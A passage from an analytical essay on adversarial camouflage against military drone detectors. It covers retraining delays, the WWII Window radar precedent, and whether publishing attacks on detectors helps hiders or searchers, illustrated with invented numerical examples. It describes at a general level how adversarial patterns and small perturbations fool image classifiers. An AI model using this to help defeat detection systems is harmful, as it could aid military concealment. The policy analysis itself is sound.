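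Moore said the process can be much slower elsewhere. She worried about models that engineers update only twice a year, because an enemy who saw that tyres no longer worked could put something else on the wings the next day. Her command was therefore testing tools that let analysts label new pictures and retrain a model without an engineer. About 100 firms applied, and she planned to give models from five of them to five groups of users to work with without the firms' help.

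An army trying to hide its trucks also faces delays. Stripes take little time to design, but computing a pattern can take most of a day. Painting a fleet takes longer, because each truck has to come off the road. Learning whether the paint worked may take longest, because the army would have to compare losses across hundreds of trucks.

A simple model shows how these delays interact. Suppose an army paints its fleet at a steady rate over $p$ days, and the enemy's drones receive an update $d$ days after the first painted truck appears. If the paint works perfectly until then and not at all afterwards, the average truck gets this many days of protection:

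$$\text{protection}=\begin{cases} \dfrac{d^2}{2p} & \text{if } d \le p\\[2mm] d-\dfrac{p}{2} & \text{if } d > p\end{cases}$$

The table assumes that painting the fleet takes 20 days.

| Time until the update | Average protection per truck |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.2 days |
| 30 days | 20 days |
| 182 days | 172 days |

The paint is hardly worth applying if the enemy updates its detectors in a week, because most trucks receive it after it has stopped working. If the update takes six months, the paint protects every truck for most of that time. Even against the faster enemy, the army could give every truck the full seven days of protection by painting them all under cover and sending them out together. The photographs from Russia suggest instead that a few painted trucks appeared first, where people could photograph them with their phones.

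Repainting a larger fleet of trucks costs more, but one retrained model can be copied to any number of drones. Rearranging tyres on a few dozen bombers is much easier, so Moore's scenario, in which the enemy changes the covering overnight, is more realistic for an air base than for a supply fleet. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to train a detector against an endless series of dazzle patterns.

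### Hunting the stripes

Newdick points out that Ukraine could update its drones to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. A striped truck would then be easier to find than a plain one. Van Etten's experiment with a patch detector had already shown this danger.

Such a detector would also make mistakes. Branka Marijan of the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares told France 24 that software trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. The roads in question carry both military and civilian traffic. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 50 of them are striped military trucks. A detector that finds 90 percent of the striped trucks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles would report 45 trucks correctly and 19 other vehicles by mistake, so about 30 percent of its reports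 would be wrong.

An operator who checks each report could reject most of these errors, but a drone attacking on its own could not rely on that check. The side trying to avoid detection could also exploit a stripe detector by painting stripes on wrecks.

### Thermal cameras and human operators

Paint is less useful against a thermal camera, which detects heat. Marijan said that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both thermal and ordinary cameras, and that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the drone relied mainly on the thermal camera. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told France 24 that the paint's effectiveness depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

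Paint can change a thermal image slightly. Dark paint absorbs more sunlight than white paint, so on a sunny day the dark stripes on a truck may become warmer and show up faintly. But a warm engine would still stand out, and the effect of the paint would fade at night. Tyres on a wing cover the metal with thick rubber, so they probably change the thermal image more than paint does.

Human operators limit the value of stripes even more. Humphreys said a person can easily see through the disguise, and Brave1's spokesman said a human always authorises a strike. In July 2026, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* still described battlefield drones as flown by remote operators, though it predicted that AI would take over more of the work.

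Stripes painted on a truck are likely to attract the attention of an operator watching video from a single drone. They can protect the truck when an operator oversees several drones and looks only at what the software flags, because a truck the software misses may go unseen. Once an operator has selected the truck, the stripes may help the drone follow it, since tracking software usually works better on strong contrasts. The paint should therefore become more useful as drones do more of the searching on their own.

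### The precedent of Window

Zhang and colleagues compare the fragility of military AI with the contest over radar in the Second World War. Drawing on the work of the historian Alfred Price, they conclude that the important thing was to be quick to notice that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. In the best-known case, bombers dropped strips of foil, which the British code-named Window, to confuse radar.

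A metal strip reflects radar strongly when it is about half as long as the radar's waves. The German Würzburg radar worked at about 560 megahertz, which gives a length of

$$\frac{c}{2f}=\frac{3\times10^8}{2\times5.6\times10^8}\approx 0.27 \text{ metres}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light in metres per second and $f$ is the frequency in hertz. Thousands of strips drifting down together filled the radar screens with false echoes and hid the bombers among them.

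Britain had tested the strips, code-named Window, by 1942 but held them back, fearing that Germany would copy them and blind British radar. Germany had developed the same thing, called Düppel, and kept it secret for the same reason. By the summer of 1943, Britain was sending hundreds of bombers over Germany at night, while German raids on Britain had become much smaller, so Britain had more to gain than to lose from using Window. It first did so against Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of the 791 bombers it sent, or 1.5 percent, compared with around 6 percent on earlier raids on the city.

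German air defences recovered within months. Single-seat fighters searched for bombers by eye in the light of fires and searchlights, and night fighters received a new radar, the SN-2, which used a much longer wavelength and was hardly affected by the existing strips. In July 1944 a German night fighter carrying an SN-2 landed in England by mistake. The British examined the radar and used strips of a suitable length against it. Today, capturing a drone whose detector can be read would give the same kind of help to the side trying to hide from it.

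Window also shows that using a countermeasure reveals it to the enemy. Once the strips had fallen on Germany, anyone could pick one up and measure it. Paint on a truck is just as easy to examine, so an army with a computed pattern has reason to save it for an important operation and then use it on many vehicles at once, as Britain did with Window over Hamburg.

Methods for making adversarial patterns have been public for more than a decade, so no army can hope that its rivals have not thought of them. Britain and Germany could each hope that about foil strips, although both were wrong. An army can still keep secret a particular pattern, the detector it was computed against and the date of its first use. Publishing a pattern gives the other side a chance to retrain its detector before any vehicle carries the pattern. German radar crews had no such warning before Britain dropped foil strips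 over Hamburg.

A detector may also be quicker to fix than German radar was. Germany needed new radar sets to avoid interference from the strips, and these took months to build and install, whereas a detector may need only new training images and a software update. A surprise pattern should therefore work for less time than Window did, provided that the searching side notices it. Every German radar operator near Hamburg could see at once that something was wrong, but a detector that misses a truck gives its operator no sign of the error.

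## Does publication help the searching side or the hiding side more?

A published attack reaches both sides on the same day. Each side's benefit depends on what it already knew, whether it can use the paper, and how well anyone can repair the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out these conditions for research in general. Some knowledge favours attackers by its nature. In their example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

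In their terms, the hiding side is the attacker, because it attacks the detector, and the searching side is the defender. They focused mainly on people who misuse AI in civilian life and left out military instability. Their attackers and defenders are usually different people, whereas every large army both hides and searches. A country that publishes an attack therefore has to weigh the effects on its own hiding and searching and on its rival's.

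### Why software is an uncertain guide

People who publish attacks on AI often borrow their reasons from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for fear of misuse. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Researchers who released similar programs also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such programs anyway and that defenders need to see an attack to prepare for it.

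Shevlane and Dafoe object that these arguments depend on facts about software flaws that may not hold elsewhere. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and users receive the fix automatically over the internet. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery.

The balance can change if any of these facts is missing. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. A burglar only had to read the paper to learn the method, but the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though he was following the normal practice of his field, computer security.

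Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because these misuses exploit social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant share of cases.

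Their argument about social habits doesn't carry over to object detectors, because a detector is a file of numbers and a crew can load a new one before the next flight. But a detector's weakness to patterns isn't confined to one faulty line of code, and nobody yet has a repair that works against every pattern. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, compares weaknesses of this kind to hardware flaws, which are notoriously hard to fix.

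Responsible disclosure also requires somebody to notify. Tramèr and colleagues could write to the designers of the thirteen defences they broke. A researcher whose pattern fools a public detector can warn its maintainers, but doesn't know which armies have built on it and may not want to warn all of them. In July 2022, CSET and Stanford University held a workshop on how far standard security procedures can handle flaws in AI systems and what prevents people from sharing accurate information about those flaws (CSET, 2023).

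### The framework applied to detectors

Most armies that can compute a camouflage pattern would know how to do it without any particular paper. Two groups found the basic method independently in 2013, and Chinese military institutes now develop their own methods. Laboratories outside the United States also attack American products. Lohn recounts that the Chinese company Tencent demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars in 2019, one of which made a car veer while driving.

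Engineers have also known for years that patterns can fool the detectors they build, so a new paper seldom alerts them to the general problem. It can still show which patterns work on which detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe note that such detail is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and detectors have many.

The two sides differ more in their ability to use what they read. Publication makes the most difference to those who can apply a method but couldn't have invented it, a group in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". In an invented example, a paper raises the chance of using a method from 0 to 5 percent for a militia with no programmers, from 20 to 80 percent for a middle-sized army with a good technical university, and from 90 to 98 percent for a great power. The middle-sized army gains 60 percentage points, the militia 5 and the great power 8.

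An army that buys finished drones from abroad may be able to hide better without being able to search better. Computing a candidate pattern takes public software and a rented graphics card, as the student and supervisor in Canberra showed. Hardening a detector against such patterns takes labelled pictures, access to the detector's weights, and tests for new false alarms. The army may have none of these and would have to wait for the seller to harden the detector.

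Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. The researchers who built Grover, a program that writes fake news, discarded the articles that their detector recognised as machine-written. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. A hiding side could likewise generate many patterns and keep only those that a published patch finder misses.

Retraining works well against a known pattern and gives some protection against unfamiliar ones, but no published defence that runs fast enough on a small drone stops every pattern. A surveillance system that also has radar and human analysts needs a general defence much less. Its best protection came from ordinary engineering and would exist without any papers on attacks.

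Armies can deploy a defence more easily than the owners of master-key buildings can, because one headquarters can order every unit to load a new model. This is harder if the drones come from dozens of firms, each with its own detector to retrain, or if many of the drones can't run a larger model.

### When secrecy pays

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War were told that loose lips sink ships. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains how both can be good advice. Peter Swire, a law professor, compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but anyone who gets past it can tell the others where it is. Secrecy therefore protects best against a first attack, and worst against attackers who can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share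 what they learn. Hackers can do all three with little effort, and the American military was at the time reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

A pattern on a truck resembles Swire's pit, because using it reveals it. A detector is more like his hidden camera, which an intruder can walk past without learning that it is there or what it captured. By this reasoning, a searching side can keep its detector secret for longer than a hiding side can keep its pattern secret.

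Keeping a detector secret protects it less than it seems to, because a pattern computed on one detector often works on another. Swire suggests shipping software in many slightly different versions so that one attack doesn't defeat them all. An army could load different detectors on different drones for the same reason, but they would have to differ enough that a pattern made for one doesn't work on the others.

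Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Military secrets belong at the bottom left because an army knows who its defenders are and can order them to act. An air force that discovers its detector misses bombers with tyres on their wings can tell its own programmers privately, so it has no need to publish the flaw. A university paper on YOLO fits better at the bottom right because it helps both people who want to fool the detector and people who want to improve it.

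Another reason for military secrecy, according to Swire's earlier paper, is that armies have traditionally kept the expertise for their equipment in-house or with contractors and have little to learn from outsiders. That is much less true of detectors, because universities and companies produced the main designs, the public training pictures and the attack software. An army that persuaded them to stop publishing would lose the help of many of the people most likely to find faults in its detectors.

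He also expects government agencies to keep more secret than they should, because they face no competition. A defence ministry might classify a poor test result to hide it from an enemy, but this would also hide it from the legislators who fund the system. In wartime, he writes, a prudent designer assumes that a determined enemy already knows of any flaw the designer knows about. If that assumption is right, publishing a paper about the flaw does little extra harm.

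### The case for the searching side

The searching side has to know about a weakness before it can repair it, and it is better placed than the hiding side to learn from a paper. It can run every published attack on its own detector with full access, see exactly which ones work, and retrain the detector. The hiding side has to test its patterns on a substitute and may never find out whether they worked on the real detector.

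Tramèr and colleagues accept that someone could use their methods against a system in service, but believe that their work helps people designing defences far more than it helps malicious actors. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a known attack is often easy to train against, and a paper can provide the training example before anyone has used the attack to disguise a truck.

Attack papers can help even a searching side that never retrains its detectors, because its engineers can immediately use the results to choose the detector that resists best. In tests reported in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, the splinter patterns lowered the score of YOLOv9e by only about a third as much as that of YOLOv10s. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers computed the patterns on another version of YOLOv10. But that can't explain all of it, because YOLOv9s, a smaller version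 of YOLOv9e, did almost as badly as YOLOv10s.

The best reply is that the hiding side can use the paper's method to compute a new pattern that the detector wasn't retrained on. In the tests of repeated attack and retraining on YOLOv10, the side that moved last had the advantage. The argument also assumes that somebody does the testing. A published weakness will stay in the detector if its owner has no team to read the paper.

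### The case for the hiding side

Lohn shows how easy an attack can be. He took a photograph of Healy Hall, a grand stone building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the photograph a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After he made changes too small for a person to notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. He made several versions in an afternoon, each with no more than 20 lines of code and about a second of computing on a free online service.

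Lohn writes that attackers can generally move faster than defenders, and that retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack. A published method can produce an unlimited number of patterns, while each round of retraining covers only some of them. On this view, publication helps the hiding side even if every paper comes with a defence.

But Lohn attacked an image file using an exact copy of the classifier, and he acknowledges that getting an attack to its victim can be much harder than writing the code. For an army, most of the cost is painting. Suppose, with invented figures, that computing a new pattern costs $100, painting a truck costs $300, and retraining and testing a detector costs $100,000. Repainting 1,000 trucks would then cost $300,000, three times as much as the retraining. Painting 50 parked aircraft at $300 each would cost only $15,000, so the hiding side would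 regain its cost advantage with a small fleet.

Lohn also co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' RAND report two years later, which calls updating a model against a known attack "often trivial". The two statements are compatible because the report is about one known attack, while *Hacking AI* is mostly about attacks in general. An army that can repaint its vehicles only once a season shows its enemy one known pattern for months, but if it can change its covers every night, the enemy's task is much closer to defending against attacks in general.

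### The case that it hardly matters

Publication would make little difference to either side if field conditions determine whether an attack works. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) points out that academic work on attacks often ignores operational conditions and that the attacks may fail in real situations. It adds that an attacker who already has network access will often find ordinary hacking a more practical way to attack a system's AI component.

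Crude methods may also work better than adversarial attacks, and an army can use them without knowing anything about such attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on recordings of Mandarin speech, using a program that identified the right speaker 82 percent of the time. A well-known adversarial attack, which adds noise that people can't hear, lowered this to 70 percent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison was unfair to the adversarial attack, because its designers meant it to fool programs that transcribe speech, not programs that recognise speakers.

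Mud, smoke, nets and trees are the equivalent of static for vision systems. To use them well, the hiding side must know the local terrain and the height and routes of the enemy's drones, which no university paper will contain. On this view, papers also do little to help the searching side harden its detectors, since the patterns they describe don't work in the field anyway.

This view fits large surveillance systems better than cheap attack drones, which fly close enough for their cameras to capture a pattern clearly. Since RAND's trial, researchers have also published ways to account for changing light, awkward angles and the limits of printers. If some of these methods work on real vehicles, publication will have helped overcome the field conditions that made it seem unimportant.

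### Two countries and one paper

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on hardening. Countries A and B search for each other's vehicles with the same kind of detector, which misses 20 percent of them. Then a paper describes a new attack. Both countries put the resulting patterns on all their vehicles, and each hardens some of its detectors. An unhardened detector now misses 50 percent of vehicles and a hardened one misses 15 percent. If a country hardens a share $h$ of its detectors, its average miss rate in percent is

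$$m = 15h + 50(1-h)$$

| Country | Detectors hardened | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 39.5% | +19.5 points |
| B | 80% | 20% | 22% | +2 points |

Both countries now miss more vehicles, so publication has helped the hiding side, but it has helped B much more than A. If each country has 1,000 vehicles in the field, A misses 195 more of B's vehicles than before, while B misses only 20 more of A's. A country would have to harden about 86 percent of its detectors to search at least as well as it did before publication.

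The result changes if the countries don't rely equally on detectors. Suppose each country does part of its searching by other means, such as radar and human observers, which still miss 20 percent of vehicles.

| Share of searching done by detectors | Rise in A's miss rate | Rise in B's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A 100%, B 100% | 19.5 points | 2 points |
| A 50%, B 50% | 9.8 points | 1 point |
| A 20%, B 100% | 3.9 points | 2 points |
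| A 5%, B 100% | 1 point | 2 points |

If B does all its searching with detectors, A comes out ahead only when it uses them for less than about a tenth of its own searching. An army with poor detectors that it hardly uses can therefore gain from a paper at the expense of an army with good ones. Lohn argues similarly that the United States has the most to lose if AI is vulnerable, because it is among the countries best placed to benefit from AI. He suggests that promoting restraint in attacking AI systems might be wise.

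The example assumes that neither country would have had the attack without the paper. Suppose instead that there is a chance $q$ that the rival would have found it secretly and used it unnoticed against unhardened detectors. The expected miss rate without publication is then $20 + 30q$ percent. This exceeds A's miss rate with publication, 39.5 percent, only if $q$ is above 65 percent, but it exceeds B's, 22 percent, once $q$ is above about 7 percent. A country that hardens quickly should therefore welcome publication even if it thinks a secret discovery unlikely, while a slow one should prefer that nobody publishes unless it thinks a secret discovery quite likely.

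The example also has the pattern on every vehicle. If only half of A's vehicles carry it, B's unhardened detectors miss 35 percent of them on average. If its hardened detectors still miss 15 percent, B's overall miss rate is 19 percent, lower than before the paper came out.

The most doubtful assumption is that a hardened detector misses fewer vehicles than the original did before the attack existed. Retraining restored RAND's radar detector to just below its original score. If hardened detectors in the example miss 20 percent instead of 15, A's miss rate rises by 21 points and B's by 6. Hardening could then limit the damage to the searching side but couldn't leave it better off than before publication.

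### What researchers release

Researchers can publish an idea without the method, or a method without the code. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a new scientific insight to matter most to capable groups that couldn't quite discover it themselves. Code matters more to less capable groups, since capable ones can rebuild it from the paper. The table applies this reasoning to attacks on detectors. Its entries are judgements based on evidence about transfer, retraining and field trials, not measurements.

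| What is released | Who gains most | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that patterns can fool detectors | Whichever side hadn't thought of it | Permanent, but largely used up since 2013 |
| A method for computing patterns | Capable institutes on both sides | Years, because it works on each new detector |
| Code | Smaller armies and firms, for both hiding and testing | Months to years |
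| A finished pattern | The searching side, if it retrains quickly | Until the next update of the detector |
| Results on military imagery | The rival of whoever owns the detector | Until the owner fixes or replaces the detector |

A finished pattern may be among the least useful publications to the hiding side, even though an army could print it at once. The searching side can add the pattern to its training data, and the pattern may not fool that side's detector or match the colours of the local terrain. It would be dangerous mainly to a searching side that updates its models infrequently, such as twice a year.

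A published table of scores on military imagery would help the hiding side even though it contains nothing to print, because that side usually has no other way to learn how well its patterns work against the real detector. A result showing that an attack fails would be useful too, because a rival could stop paying for that kind of camouflage.

Swire's earlier paper describes a compromise from computer security. Richard Smith, a privacy and security expert, revealed flaws in popular programs in enough detail for professionals to understand them, but without giving most hackers a script to follow. Many hackers then depended on scripts and were stuck if one step failed. This compromise would work less well against an army, whose engineers can fill in missing steps, but it would still slow down militias and small armed groups.

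### What withholding would achieve

Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, because every researcher could use it. They think researchers should instead consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sound advice for a profession setting its own rules, but a government can restrain only its own laboratories and has to allow for what foreign ones will publish.

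Suppose that $n$ groups work independently, and that each would make a particular discovery and publish it at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a year. The average wait until somebody publishes is

$$\frac{1}{n\lambda}$$

If ten groups would each take five years on average, the average wait for the first published result is six months. If one group withholds its results, the wait grows by 20 days. If one country silences five of the groups, the wait grows to a year. These numbers are invented too, and real groups read each other's papers, so silencing half of them would probably slow the other half. It would also slow that country's own work on defences.

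The basic idea of adversarial attacks is already public and can't be withheld. A country that withheld a new method might gain weeks or months, which it could use to harden its own detectors. Withholding code would do little to hinder a great power, but more to hinder a small army that can use published code and can't write its own. A country that withholds its work can still read everyone else's papers, but it loses the outsiders who would have checked its results and found the mistakes.

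Secrecy is more useful for finished patterns and military test results, because other countries can't easily reproduce them. A foreign group may discover the same method, but it is very unlikely to produce the same pattern, and it lacks the detector and classified pictures used in the tests. Withholding a pattern protects the hiding side until the pattern is first used, while withholding test results protects the searching side for as long as the detector's weakness remains.

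A lack of test results can also slow the hiding side. The Fraunhofer group released its code without physical tests, so a rival army that downloaded it would still have to test whether the cloth worked on a real soldier.

### Fewer mistaken strikes

A country might not mind a rival improving its detector if the rival then hit fewer civilians. Some attacks cause the kind of error that leads to mistaken strikes. In a well-known experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, a pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made software label the turtle a rifle. A detector that resisted such patterns would be less likely to mistake a harmless object for a weapon.

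Most research on hiding concerns the opposite error, a missed target, and reducing misses doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. Suppose 100 military trucks carrying adversarial patterns share a road with 900 civilian vehicles. The numbers in the table are again invented.

| Detector | Military trucks reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 50 | 9 | 15% |
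| Hardened, same rate of false alarms | 85 | 9 | 10% |
| Hardened, three times the false alarms | 85 | 27 | 24% |
| Hardened, a third of the false alarms | 85 | 3 | 3% |

In the second row, a smaller share of the detector's reports is wrong, but it still reports nine civilian vehicles. If drones attack everything it reports, hardening saves no civilians, and the other side loses 35 more trucks. If there are only 50 drones, and they are sent to reports chosen at random, hardening lowers the expected number of civilian vehicles hit from 7.6 to 4.8. The third row shows how hardening can go wrong, for instance if engineers lower the detector's threshold to catch camouflaged trucks.

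Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues say in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that this happened because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental escalation and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

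A hardened detector partly meets the first condition, because a mistaken strike on a neutral ship or a hospital can widen a war that neither side wants to widen. But it also finds more of the other side's trucks, whereas a Permissive Action Link didn't make Soviet missiles any better at hitting American cities. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety research can improve a rival's capabilities in this way, and they also point to the danger of exposing sensitive information.

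Both sides therefore benefit most clearly from work that reduces false alarms without changing how well detectors find military vehicles. Rivals could agree on a common set of test pictures of ambulances, buses, fishing boats and farm machinery, and on a way to count how often a detector mistakes them for targets. Such an agreement would resemble the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider among the more suitable areas for cooperation.

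Even publishing an army's detector scores for each kind of civilian vehicle could help the hiding side, because its enemy would learn which disguise was safest for a supply truck. Russia has already disguised a supply truck as a civilian vehicle. An agreement could reduce this danger by having armies share the pictures and counting rules but keep their scores secret.
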